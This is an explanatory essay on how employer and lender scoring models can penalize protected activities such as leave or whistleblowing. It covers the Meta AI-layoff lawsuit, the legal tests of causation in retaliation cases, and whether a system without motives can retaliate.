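# Certifying that a model does not penalize people for exercising protected rights

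## How a model can penalize someone for using a legal right

A protected activity is an act that the law forbids others to punish, such as reporting fraud, taking medical leave, joining a union or disputing a debt. Punishing someone for such an act is retaliation. It can take the form of an adverse decision, meaning one that harms the person, such as a dismissal, a demotion, a lower ranking or a refusal of credit. Employers and lenders now make many such decisions with the help of models that turn a person's records into a score. A certificate that a model does not penalize protected activity would be a checkable statement that a named model meets a stated condition, together with its assumptions and margin of error. The choice of condition depends on how a penalty can get into a score.

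American law has no general rule against retaliation and protects these acts statute by statute. The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible workers up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave a year for a serious illness, a new child or the care of a close relative, and employers may not hold that leave against them. The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from firing workers for organizing a union. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from turning down applicants because they exercised, in good faith, their rights under the federal consumer credit laws, such as the right to challenge an error on a credit card bill.

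Most writing about discrimination by models concerns statuses such as race, sex and age. Data about an activity, such as taking leave, differ from data about a status, partly because people have at least some choice about the activity. A worker who falls ill, for example, still chooses whether to ask for leave. People who make that choice may already differ from people who do not. A worker whose illness slowed her down in the spring, and who took leave in the summer, would have a weak spring record even if nobody had retaliated against her.

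An activity also has a date, which a status usually lacks, so an auditor can separate a worker's records from before and after a complaint. A rating that a manager entered in March is unlikely to be a response to a complaint in May, unless the manager expected the complaint. Later records are harder to interpret because the activity changes what the employer records. If a worker takes leave in July, for example, July's figures will have a gap, but June's will be unaffected. The same person can have a protected status and engage in a protected activity. Pregnancy and disability are statuses, while taking pregnancy leave and asking for an accommodation, such as a change of duties or equipment, are activities.

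### Four ways the penalty reaches the score

Suppose a worker takes leave and then loses her job in a layoff. The claim that she lost it because of the leave compares what happened with a counterfactual in which the same worker, in the same quarter, did not take leave and everything that does not depend on the leave stayed the same. Nobody observes this counterfactual, so people have to infer it from colleagues, earlier records or knowledge of how the score works.

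A causal graph organizes this inference in a drawing. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another when a change in the first directly changes the second. Here, arrows run from leave to days worked, from days worked to logged output, and from logged output to the score. Leave can do harm through any unbroken chain of arrows from leave to the layoff. The graph can also include causes of the leave. If illness has arrows to both leave and output, simply comparing leave-takers with their colleagues mixes the effect of the illness with the effect of the leave.

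The simplest way a model can penalize someone for using a legal right is direct use, in which changing only the record of the protected activity changes the model's output. For example, a credit model uses billing disputes directly if it has a column for them and gives a lower score to anyone with an entry in it. Deleting the column ends the direct use, but the disputes may still affect the score through other columns that nobody thought of as sensitive.

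Information about a protected activity can reach a model through a proxy, which is an input, or a combination of inputs, that reveals the activity well enough to stand in for it. For example, the organizer of a union drive may message dozens of colleagues in other departments within a few weeks. If an employer feeds message traffic into a model that predicts who will quit, the data contain a fair indication of who is organizing, even though no column is labeled "union". Claims about proxies have begun to get past the first stage of litigation. *Mobley v. Workday* is a suit over software that screens job applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let one plaintiff's disability claim go forward after the plaintiff added allegations of proxy discrimination. Disability is a status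 rather than an activity, but ordinary data can reveal both in the same way. How much an input must reveal to count as a proxy is disputed, and there are several formal tests.

A mediator is a quantity that the protected activity itself changes and that then affects the decision, even if it doesn't reveal the activity. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note to employers, describes a programmer who takes twelve weeks of leave and so submits less code than a colleague who worked straight through. A system that adds up total output without adjusting for the absence penalizes her for the leave. This doesn't require machine learning, since a clerk adding up the same figures by hand would reach the same result. The same thing can happen in credit. Federal law lets a cardholder withhold payment on a disputed charge while the card issuer investigates, and a score that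 counts unpaid balances may drop in the meantime.

The same data can lead a model to penalize leave in two ways. Twelve weeks without submitted code lower the year's total, and the gap also reveals the leave. Dividing output by days present corrects only the total, so a model that also receives the weekly figures can still detect the gap and penalize it.

Finally, a model can learn the penalty from past decisions that were themselves retaliatory. For example, a bank might train a promotion model to predict its managers' choices, using ten years of decisions in which they passed over employees who had reported misconduct. An accurate model would then mark down people who resemble those whistleblowers. Ordinary accuracy testing will not expose the fault, because the test data come from the same managers and the penalty counts as a correct prediction. However, the model can single out future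 whistleblowers only if some input still holds a trace of their reporting, such as a transfer to another branch soon afterwards.

### The suit against Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and it made the cuts on May 20. Twenty-six of the employees it had chosen sued on July 13 in federal court in Northern California, as Doe 1 to Doe 26. The trade publication Carrier Management reported that the case appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. All 26 say they had taken or requested protected leave, or sought an accommodation, in the 24 months before Meta selected them, according to Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, count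 eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who had taken parental leave.

The plaintiffs' central allegation is that Meta scored, ranked and selected people with a "constellation" of internal AI systems. Finet lists the systems:

- "Metamate", an assistant built on a large language model
- "second brain" agents, which draw on an employee's messages and documents to replicate that employee's output
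- productivity scores computed from keystrokes, mouse use, screen monitoring, browser history, messages and email
- dashboards of each employee's consumption of AI tokens, the units that measure how much someone uses AI tools
- AI-assisted performance reviews, which the plaintiffs say had largely replaced reviews by managers

The dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", according to the complaint excerpts in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). A review program called Checkpoint allegedly used AI adoption as its main measure.

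The plaintiffs, quoted by Ortutay and Olson, argue that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated by an employee" on medical or family leave. A parent at home with a newborn types nothing on a company laptop and consumes no tokens. The plaintiffs say that Meta neither paused the measurements during leave nor corrected for them afterwards. This is a claim about mediators. Finet's account says employees reported that their Checkpoint scores dropped sharply after vacations as well as after protected leave, which fits this reading well. A score that falls with any absence still penalizes leave, even though it doesn't single leave out. Elsewhere in the complaint, one plaintiff does allege hostility to leave, saying a manager warned him that he would end up on the layoff list if he took medical leave.

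The plaintiffs rely on the FMLA, the Americans with Disabilities Act, two federal statutes on pregnancy and the laws of several states, including California's rules on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025. They also claim disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than another and the job does not require it. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so a system that records leave as poor performance would disadvantage them more than men. This claim compares the sexes, whereas the retaliation question is whether an individual worker was penalized for taking leave.

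Meta told the press, "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI." The statement does not address whether those people relied on figures that were lower because employees had taken leave.

Meta's employees sign agreements to take workplace disputes individually to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides in place of a judge and jury. The agreements make an exception for temporary court orders, so the plaintiffs asked the court only to keep them employed until their arbitrations ended. They sought first an emergency order and then a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer.

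On July 17 Judge William Orrick denied the emergency order. He reasoned that the loss of wages, insurance and stock was not irreparable because back pay and damages could later compensate for it. He treated immigration status differently because four plaintiffs held visas that depended on their jobs, and he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected those four. He also wrote that the plaintiffs had raised at least "serious questions going to the merits", as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. In federal courts in the western states, this is a lower standard than likely success, so the plaintiffs' lawyers overstated the significance of those words in public.

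The plaintiffs' case was weak on evidence. Orrick wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened", and he felt bound to accept Meta's account because they had nothing to rebut it with (Wiessner, *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*). He said he might change his mind if they found evidence of how Meta had used AI. He added that the credibility of Meta's witnesses would have to be tested during arbitration through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony (Black, 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*).

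Meta filed its explanation on July 23 in a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department. According to CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*, Doan swore that business leaders had to choose from a fixed list of criteria: job level, past performance, latest performance rating, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills, and a manager's number of reports and distance from the chief executive. She swore that AI did not select or rank anyone or calculate performance scores. She also said that the activity-monitoring tool the plaintiffs pointed to came into use only on April 22, when selection was well under way, and that the decision-makers had no access to its data. By her account, they could not see who had taken leave and assessed everyone "uniformly".

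If the declaration is accurate, it rules out direct use but does much less to rule out a mediator. If leave lowers someone's score on a criterion, that criterion counts against them even when managers apply it to everyone alike, and this uniform treatment is what the plaintiffs complain of. Performance ratings were on Meta's list, and they decided the selection of at least two of the four visa holders. CXM points out that Doan did not address whether an employee's use of AI tools had affected those ratings. According to Wiessner's summary, Meta had said the previous week that it did not base performance reviews on AI usage. Even if that is right, a rating can fall after leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

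Doan also defended the individual choices, saying that Doe 4, a scientist on parental leave when Meta notified him, had a lower performance record than the colleagues Meta kept, and that 13 people in his group who were on leave or had recently taken it stayed. That comparison shows that some people who took leave kept their jobs, but it cannot establish the point at issue, which is whether Doe 4 would have lost his job without the leave. The explanation for Doe 15, an engineer, is stronger because it relies on the order of events. Meta says that his low rating came before both his illness and his request for leave.

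Meta opposed the longer injunction on August 10, warning of "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations". It argued that the plaintiffs could get everything they wanted in the individual arbitrations they had already begun, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At the hearing on August 24, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction. He did not think the record showed that they would probably succeed, and he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, as Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*.

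Arbitration may keep the answer private. Christine Webber, a plaintiffs' lawyer who was not involved in the case, told Wiessner that a worker who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates cannot share the proof with other employees. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, told Black that he expects the decisions to be confidential and to have little value as precedent.

The plaintiffs have asked for an independent audit that would come close to a certificate. It would examine the inputs, weights and outputs of the selection, establish whether leave status "or any proxy" was among the inputs, recompute the scores without the effects of leave and accommodation, and name any plaintiff whose selection is no longer justified. Orrick said they could pursue this request in arbitration.

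### A layoff score in numbers

To remove the effects of leave from a score, an auditor has to know what the inputs would have been without the leave. Those values are disputed at Meta, but in an invented example the auditor can calculate them because every arrow in the causal graph is an equation.

An employer scores its workers once a quarter. A worker who takes no leave works 60 days, and a worker who takes leave works 30. Daily output depends on the worker alone, and leave does not change it. The manager rates everyone 4, except that he resents leave and gives anyone who takes it 3.6. The equations are:

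- logged output = daily output × days worked
- score = 0.05 × logged output + manager's rating

The employer lays off anyone who scores below 6. If a worker with a daily output of 1.0 takes no leave, she logs 60 units and scores 0.05 × 60 + 4 = 7.0, so she keeps her job. If she takes leave, she logs 30 units and scores 0.05 × 30 + 3.6 = 5.1, so she is laid off. The table also shows a faster and a slower colleague.

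| Daily output | Score without leave | Score with leave | Result without leave | Result with leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.85 | keeps job | loses job |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 | keeps job | loses job |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.35 | loses job | loses job |

Both inputs to the score are mediators, because taking leave lowers logged output by removing workdays and lowers the rating by provoking the manager. Only the effect on the rating involves ill will. The employer could still truthfully swear that its formula does not include leave status and treats everybody alike. Nobody trained the formula on past decisions, so past retaliation did not shape it.

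The worker with a daily output of 1.5 is the most productive of the three, and she loses the most points for taking leave, 2.65, because each day she misses takes more output off her total. A colleague producing 0.75 a day would log the same 45 units over a full quarter, and the formula cannot distinguish the two workers from that total. Dividing her loss between the missed days and the manager takes a separate calculation, which matters if one cause is lawful and the other is not.

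The worker with a daily output of 0.5, by contrast, would have lost her job even without the 1.15-point deduction for leave. Whether she has a legal claim depends on the statute she sues under, because some statutes require that the protected activity changed the decision and others require only that it contributed.

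## What courts mean by "because of" in retaliation cases

Many retaliation statutes forbid employers from punishing someone "because of" a protected activity. Congress and the courts have adopted several tests of causation, and the slowest worker in the layoff example would win under some of them and lose under others.

The tests also differ in who has to prove what, and how firmly. The usual standard in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that a claim is more likely true than false. If the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Some whistleblower laws hold employers to a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, which requires showing that a claim is highly probable.

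### But-for cause

A but-for cause is a fact without which the decision would have been different. Courts apply this test to retaliation claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which protects workers who oppose discrimination or take part in a discrimination complaint. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

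Naiel Nassar, a physician of Middle Eastern descent, taught at the university and treated patients at an affiliated hospital. He complained that a supervisor, Beth Levine, was biased against him, and arranged to keep working at the hospital without his faculty post. In July 2006 he resigned from the faculty, blaming Levine's harassment in his resignation letter. Her superior, Gregory Fitz, said that the letter had publicly humiliated her and that she needed public exoneration. Fitz then objected to the hospital's job offer, and the hospital withdrew it. The university's lawful explanation was that its agreement with the hospital reserved such posts for faculty members.

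The trial judge told the jurors that Nassar had to prove only that the university acted "at least in part to retaliate". On damages, the university had to prove that it would have acted the same way without his complaints. The jury found that the university had not proved this and awarded Nassar about $3.6 million, which the judge cut to about $740,000 because of a statutory cap. The Supreme Court held that Nassar had to prove that the university would not have blocked the job without a wish to retaliate, and sent the case back. The jury's finding did not settle that point, because the university's failure to prove its account did not mean that Nassar had proved his.

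Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, began with tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, under which an act normally counts as a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. He presumed that Congress had this rule in mind when it wrote "because" into Title VII, and the Court had already read the federal law against age discrimination that way. He then turned to the statute's structure. In 1991 Congress had added a weaker test to Title VII for race, color, religion, sex and national origin, without mentioning retaliation. It put that test in the section on discrimination by status, although elsewhere in the same act it referred expressly to the retaliation section too. Kennedy concluded that Congress had left retaliation out on purpose.

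He was also concerned about false claims. Retaliation charges filed with the federal employment agency had nearly doubled in 15 years, to more than 31,000 in 2012. He suggested that a worker who expects to be fired for poor performance could first make an unfounded discrimination complaint and then call the dismissal retaliation.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that the weaker test covered retaliation. The Court had held under several other statutes that punishing someone for complaining of discrimination is itself a form of discrimination, and Congress had passed the 1991 act to strengthen Title VII. She also criticized the but-for test. If an employer has both a lawful and an unlawful reason for firing someone, and either would have been enough, the person would have been fired even without the unlawful one, so the firing is not retaliation under that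 test. Tort law makes an exception when an injury has two causes and either would have been enough to produce it. Kennedy acknowledged the exception but noted that cases invoking it are rare.

Such cases may not be rare in a scoring system, because a person whose score would have fallen below the cutoff anyway can also lose points for a protected activity. But a formula weakens another of Ginsburg's objections, that juries can only guess what an employer would have decided if it had been thinking differently. An auditor who knows what the inputs would have been without the protected activity can recompute the score.

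An outcome can have more than one but-for cause. In the layoff example, the worker with a daily output of 1.0 lost her job because she took leave. But she would also have kept her job if her daily output had been 1.6, because she would have scored 0.05 × 48 + 3.6 = 6.0 even with the leave. Her leave and her output were both but-for causes, so her employer cannot defeat her claim merely by pointing to her output.

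### Tests that shift the burden to the employer

In 1991 Congress added a weaker test, the motivating-factor test. An employee who alleges discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin has to prove only that the trait was one of the employer's motives. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision without that motive, it has still broken the law, but the employee cannot get damages or the job back. The court may only declare the violation, order some changes in the employer's conduct and award limited legal fees.

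Congress was partly reversing *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had let an employer avoid liability altogether by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. That defense still applies in cases about union activity and public employees' speech.

The rule for public employees comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made to students. The Supreme Court held that an employee must first prove that constitutionally protected speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the decision. The employer then wins if it proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have reached the same decision without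 the speech.

The Court wanted to leave an employee who speaks out neither better nor worse off than one who stays silent. A school may not use protected speech to decide a close case against a teacher. But a teacher whom the school would have dropped because of his record should not keep his job merely because the speech made the school more certain of its decision.

The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that handles complaints of retaliation for union activity, adopted the same scheme in *Wright Line* (1980). Its general counsel, who prosecutes these cases, must prove that the activity was a motivating factor. The employer must then prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have taken the same action without that activity. When the Supreme Court approved the scheme in 1983, it reasoned that an employer who acted partly from an unlawful motive should bear the risk that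 nobody can separate its lawful and unlawful motives.

### *Murray v. UBS* and the contributing factor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more favorable to employees. A whistleblower must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the report was a contributing factor in the decision, meaning that it helped bring the decision about. The employer can still escape liability by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress introduced the test in 1989 for federal employees and later extended it to industries such as aviation, railroads and trucking. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Anand, Karlan and colleagues (2025), who represented the whistleblower Trevor Murray before the Supreme Court, count at least a dozen statutes that use it.

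Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to work independently of its traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him less than four weeks after the second complaint. The bank said it was cutting costs after a $2 billion trading loss and could do without his position.

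At the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla told the jurors that whistleblowing was a contributing factor if, alone or with other factors, it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. They found for him and awarded $903,300. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because Failla had not required the jurors to find an intent to retaliate.

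The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Court held that a whistleblower need not prove retaliatory intent, which it took to mean something like animus. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The justices answered that the same-decision defense protects such employers, because it depends on how they would have treated "an otherwise identical employee who had not engaged in protected activity". They did not decide whether Failla's wording was correct.

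A year later, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit rejected that wording by two votes to one. Judge Michael Park wrote that the report must actually have caused or helped to cause the dismissal. He found "tended to" too abstract, since jurors could have held UBS liable because whistleblowing generally gets people fired, without finding that it got Murray fired. He found "affect in any way" too broad because a report can affect a dismissal without making it more likely. For example, a company may consult its lawyers before firing a whistleblower it had already decided to fire for other reasons.

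Judge Myrna Pérez, dissenting, thought that no reasonable juror would have misread the instruction in these ways. In her view, it correctly required Murray to show that his report made UBS "even a little bit" more likely to fire him. She thought that "in any way" also usefully covered indirect routes to dismissal, such as moving a whistleblower to a job that the company was more likely to cut. The jurors had asked during deliberations whether "UBS" meant the final decision-maker or everyone who contributed to the decision. Pérez concluded from this question that they were considering Murray's own dismissal.

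The jury had also found that UBS failed to prove its same-decision defense, and Murray argued that this made any error in the wording irrelevant. The Second Circuit disagreed because the two findings involve different burdens. Jurors who think UBS would probably have fired Murray anyway, but are not highly confident of it, must reject the defense, so rejecting it does not mean they found that his report contributed to the firing. For the same reason, Anand and colleagues overstated the verdict when they wrote that the jury had expressly found that UBS would not have fired him but for his whistleblowing.

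Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025) reports that the ruling canceled the award and another $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills. Murray asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again (No. 25-264). His lawyers pointed out that eight other federal appeals courts and the Department of Labor define a contributing factor in almost the same words Failla had used.

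In *Brief in Opposition*, UBS's lawyers, Scalia, Hungar and colleagues (2025), called this conflict illusory. They argued that nearly all the other courts had used the phrase in cases without a jury, and that words lawyers understand can mislead jurors. They also gave examples from the trial of effects that had not harmed Murray. A human resources manager had testified that UBS would probably delay firing anyone who had complained until it had investigated. They said Schumacher had tried to save Murray's job by moving him to the trading desk. Jurors could have decided that Murray's report "affected" the dismissal by delaying it or making it less likely.

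*Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) noted that two other appeals courts had repeated the wording in 2025, after the Supreme Court's ruling. It also discussed a hypothetical that UBS had used earlier in the case. An employee named Sarah serves a single customer and reports a fraud to her employer, who thanks her. The customer learns of the fraud and leaves, and the employer fires Sarah because she has no work. On Murray's reading, her report was a contributing factor because it set off the events that led to her firing, so the employer has to prove its defense. UBS argued that a report counts only if it was one of the employer's reasons for the decision. Under that test, Sarah's claim fails before the employer has to prove anything.

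When leave lowers a score only by reducing logged output, it works the same way as Sarah's report. The Second Circuit's wording does not clearly decide such a case, because Sarah's report did help cause her dismissal.

The Supreme Court denied the petition on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Swissinfo's *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing* reports that the justices gave no reasons. A denial does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the courts remain divided. The Second Circuit's reading governs federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and most other appeals courts still use the wording it rejected.

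### How small a weight the law tolerates

Murray had asked the justices to rule that companies break the law when they let whistleblowing affect employment decisions in any way, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). For a scoring model, that would come close to requiring a weight of zero on whistleblowing. In its 2024 ruling, the Court similarly wrote that employers should not base personnel decisions on whistleblowing, "not even a little bit". But employees sue over decisions, and a small weight might not change the decision.

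Suppose a model takes 0.1 points off the score of anyone who has reported misconduct, and the employer fires everyone who scores below 6. The deduction changes the result only for people who would otherwise have scored at least 6 but less than 6.1. If 20 out of 1,000 whistleblowers fall in that range, those 20 lose their jobs because of the deduction, and each has as good a but-for claim as if it had been two points. The but-for test therefore sets no minimum deduction size below which a model is safe.

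The contributing-factor test matters for whistleblowers who would have scored below 6 anyway. The employer can argue that the deduction did not contribute to a dismissal that was already certain. The best answer is that Congress gave employers a defense if they would have made the same decision anyway, and it would have had little reason to do so if employees first had to prove the opposite. A factor must therefore be able to contribute without changing the outcome. The employee's argument is stronger still if a manager makes the final choice and uses the score only as advice, because a lower score can then make dismissal more likely, even if the manager might have chosen the same person without the deduction.

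Park's objections to the jury instruction also affect what an audit would need to measure. An average penalty across all whistleblowers does not show that the model lowered the score of a particular person who lost her job. The audit would also need to measure the direction of the effect. A model that raises whistleblowers' scores, perhaps because the employer is wary of lawsuits, gives their reports some weight but does not penalize the whistleblowers. An auditor who checks only whether the weight is zero would fail both that model and one that lowers whistleblowers' scores.

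### Unequal treatment that does not change the outcome

The FMLA has its own rule, a Department of Labor regulation (29 CFR 825.220(c)) that bars employers from treating the use of protected leave as a "negative factor" in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. It also bars them from counting that leave under "no fault" attendance policies, even though those policies penalize all absences alike, whatever the reason.

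In *Bachelder v. America West Airlines* (2001), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an employee need only prove that her leave was a negative factor in her dismissal. That court's decisions bind the judge in the Meta case. Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia adopted similar readings in 2017, largely because the law then required them to defer to reasonable regulations. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so employers now have more room to challenge the negative-factor rule. The appeals court in Atlanta had already required but-for causation for FMLA retaliation claims in *Lapham v. Walgreen* (2023).

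The FMLA can also require an employer to adjust a performance target. In *Pagel v. TIN* (2012), a salesman said his employer had held him to his usual sales targets despite his leave. The appeals court in Chicago wrote that an employer may expect normal performance on the days an employee works, but may have to change its standards to avoid penalizing him for the days he was on leave. A formula that totals a quarter's output without such a change could face the same complaint.

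In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the federal government breaks the age discrimination law if age leads it to treat an employee worse at any stage of a personnel decision, even if the final result would have been the same. Noris Babb, a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital, had sued under the part of the law that covers federal employees, which requires that personnel actions be "made free from any discrimination based on age".

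Justice Samuel Alito illustrated this with two employees competing for a promotion. The younger one scores 90 on lawful criteria and the older one scores 85. The employer takes five points off the older employee's score because of age, leaving 80, and promotes the younger one. The younger employee would have been promoted without the deduction, but age still caused the deduction, which is itself unlawful discrimination.

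Under *Babb*, a federal employee who shows only unequal treatment can ask a court to stop the practice, but must prove that the discrimination changed the decision to get the job or back pay. The ruling depends on the unusual wording of the law for federal employees. The appeals court in Atlanta has since extended it to federal employees' retaliation claims under Title VII, but *Nassar* still governs Title VII retaliation claims against private employers.

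### The three workers under each test

In the layoff example, leave was a but-for cause of the two faster workers' dismissals because it pushed their scores below the cutoff of 6. It also lowered the slowest worker's score, but it was not a but-for cause of her dismissal.

The table applies each test as if it covered leave. It assumes that a court accepts the scores in the example and treats the whole loss of points as a penalty for the leave, without separating the effect of the missed days from the effect of the manager's resentment.

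| Test | Where it applies | Two faster workers | Slowest worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Title VII retaliation | win | loses |
| Motivating factor | Title VII discrimination by status | win | proves a violation, but gets no damages or reinstatement |
| Motivating factor with a complete defense | public employees' speech, union activity | win | loses if the employer proves the same decision by a preponderance |
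| Contributing factor | Sarbanes-Oxley and similar laws | win | loses if the employer proves the same decision by clear and convincing evidence |
| Negative factor | FMLA, in some courts | win | can prove a violation, but probably gets no lost wages |
| Unequal treatment in the process | federal employees, under *Babb* | win | can have the practice stopped, but does not get her job back |

A real court would not know so exactly what the slowest worker would have scored without leave. She would have kept her job if her daily output over a full quarter had been at least 0.67, because 0.05 × 60 × 0.67 + 4 is about 6. The employer has records for only the 30 days she worked, when she averaged 0.5. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that she would have stayed below 0.67. She loses under the but-for test, because she has to show that she would probably have kept her job. She also loses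 under *Mt. Healthy* and *Wright Line*, because the employer has shown that it would probably have dismissed her anyway. She could well win under the Sarbanes-Oxley test if she has shown that her leave contributed to the dismissal, because 70 percent is hard to describe as highly probable. If the evidence were evenly balanced, she would lose under the but-for test but win under *Mt. Healthy* and *Wright Line*.

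All these results depend on comparing each worker with herself after a full quarter of work. The Supreme Court's phrase "otherwise identical employee" can also mean a colleague who took no leave but had the same reduced output. An employer would prefer that comparison because it treats the lost output as a fact about the worker instead of a consequence of her leave.

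## Whether a system without motives can retaliate

An employer that decides by model has a defense that does not depend on the tests of causation. It can argue that retaliation is something people do on purpose, and that a model has no purposes. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can retaliate against a protected activity without knowing about it.
2. Retaliation also needs a purpose, such as punishing the activity.
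3. A model has neither knowledge nor purposes.

If all three premises are right, a model cannot retaliate, no matter how much it lowers someone's score for complaining. Courts don't need to resolve the third premise, because the model is never the defendant. The employee sues the employer, which acts through its managers and other agents. When a model produced the score, the court therefore has to decide whose knowledge and purpose to attribute to the employer.

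### What the employer has to know

The first premise is largely correct. *Algorithmic Union Busting*, a 2025 law review article by Bashor, cites a 2023 decision in which the National Labor Relations Board restated that its general counsel must first prove that the employee engaged in union or other protected activity, that the employer knew of it, and that the employer was hostile to it.

The same idea appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), a disability case. Joel Hernandez had worked for a missile maker for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine in 1991 and resigned to avoid dismissal. He reapplied more than two years later with a letter from an Alcoholics Anonymous counselor about his recovery. Joanne Bockmiller, who handled the application, read in his file that he had left over "personal conduct". She rejected him under an unwritten rule against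 rehiring people who had broken conduct rules, and testified that she did not know he had been an addict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that if she truly did not know, his disability could not have played any part in her decision.

Thomas looked at what Bockmiller knew, even though the application in front of her contained a strong hint. Meta made the same kind of argument in its sworn statement that its decision-makers could not see who had taken leave.

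That argument is much weaker if the employer feeds the leave records to a model. The employer collected the records, chose to use them and acted on a score that the records changed. If an employer could learn something only through a human reader, employers could avoid liability by automating the reading. Courts have decided little on this point, but the law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. What an outside vendor knows may count too. Bashor reports that in 2024 the judge in *Mobley* accepted the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software.

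A harder case arises when the model has no leave records but can infer leave from other data. The law does not require the employer to be certain. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing chain rejected a Muslim applicant who wore a headscarf. The Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove the company knew why she wore it. An unconfirmed suspicion was enough if the company wanted to avoid accommodating her religion. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police department demoted an officer because his superiors thought he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate. The Court let him sue even though he was only collecting a yard sign for his mother.

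Federal agencies also recognize that acting on a suspicion or prediction of protected activity can be retaliation. One test in the Department of Labor's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints is whether the employer "knew or suspected" that the employee had engaged in protected activity. The EEOC, which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws, defines retaliation in its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016) as acting against someone who "has engaged, or may engage" in protected activity. A manager who fires an employee because a dashboard labels her a likely complainant would fit both descriptions.

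In all these examples, however, a person holds the belief. If the inference exists only in a model's weights, spread over hundreds of inputs, nobody at the company suspects anything. The employee's best reply comes from *Abercrombie*, where the Court distinguished knowledge from motive and held that the statute forbids a motive. Knowledge then matters mainly as evidence of why the employer acted, and the dispute is about the second premise.

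### Hostility and intentional unequal treatment

"Purpose" can mean hostility, which lawyers call animus, or just an intention to treat someone differently. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murray* that a whistleblower need not prove hostility, reasoning that discrimination normally means differential treatment and that a lack of animosity is irrelevant, according to the official syllabus on Justia. The Court gave the example of an employer who removes a whistleblower because it believes he would be happier in a job without reporting duties. Although that employer means well, it is still treating him worse because of his report.

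Justice Samuel Alito, joined only by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with the ruling but wrote separately to limit it. In his view, a whistleblower does not have to prove hostility but must still show that the employer intentionally treated him worse because of the report. The majority did not abandon intent either. It described proof of a contributing factor as the way Congress had chosen for whistleblowers to meet their burden on intent.

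An employer cannot defend a model by saying that software has no motives. The employer can still argue that nobody intended the unequal treatment, but the strength of that argument depends on how the model came to penalize people for exercising their rights.

If someone at the company wrote the penalty into the software, the intent is clear. Bashor describes a suit against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company that programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants, and the company settled in 2023. A good reason for such a rule does not make it neutral. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs involving lead to protect any children they might conceive. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional sex discrimination despite the protective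 motive.

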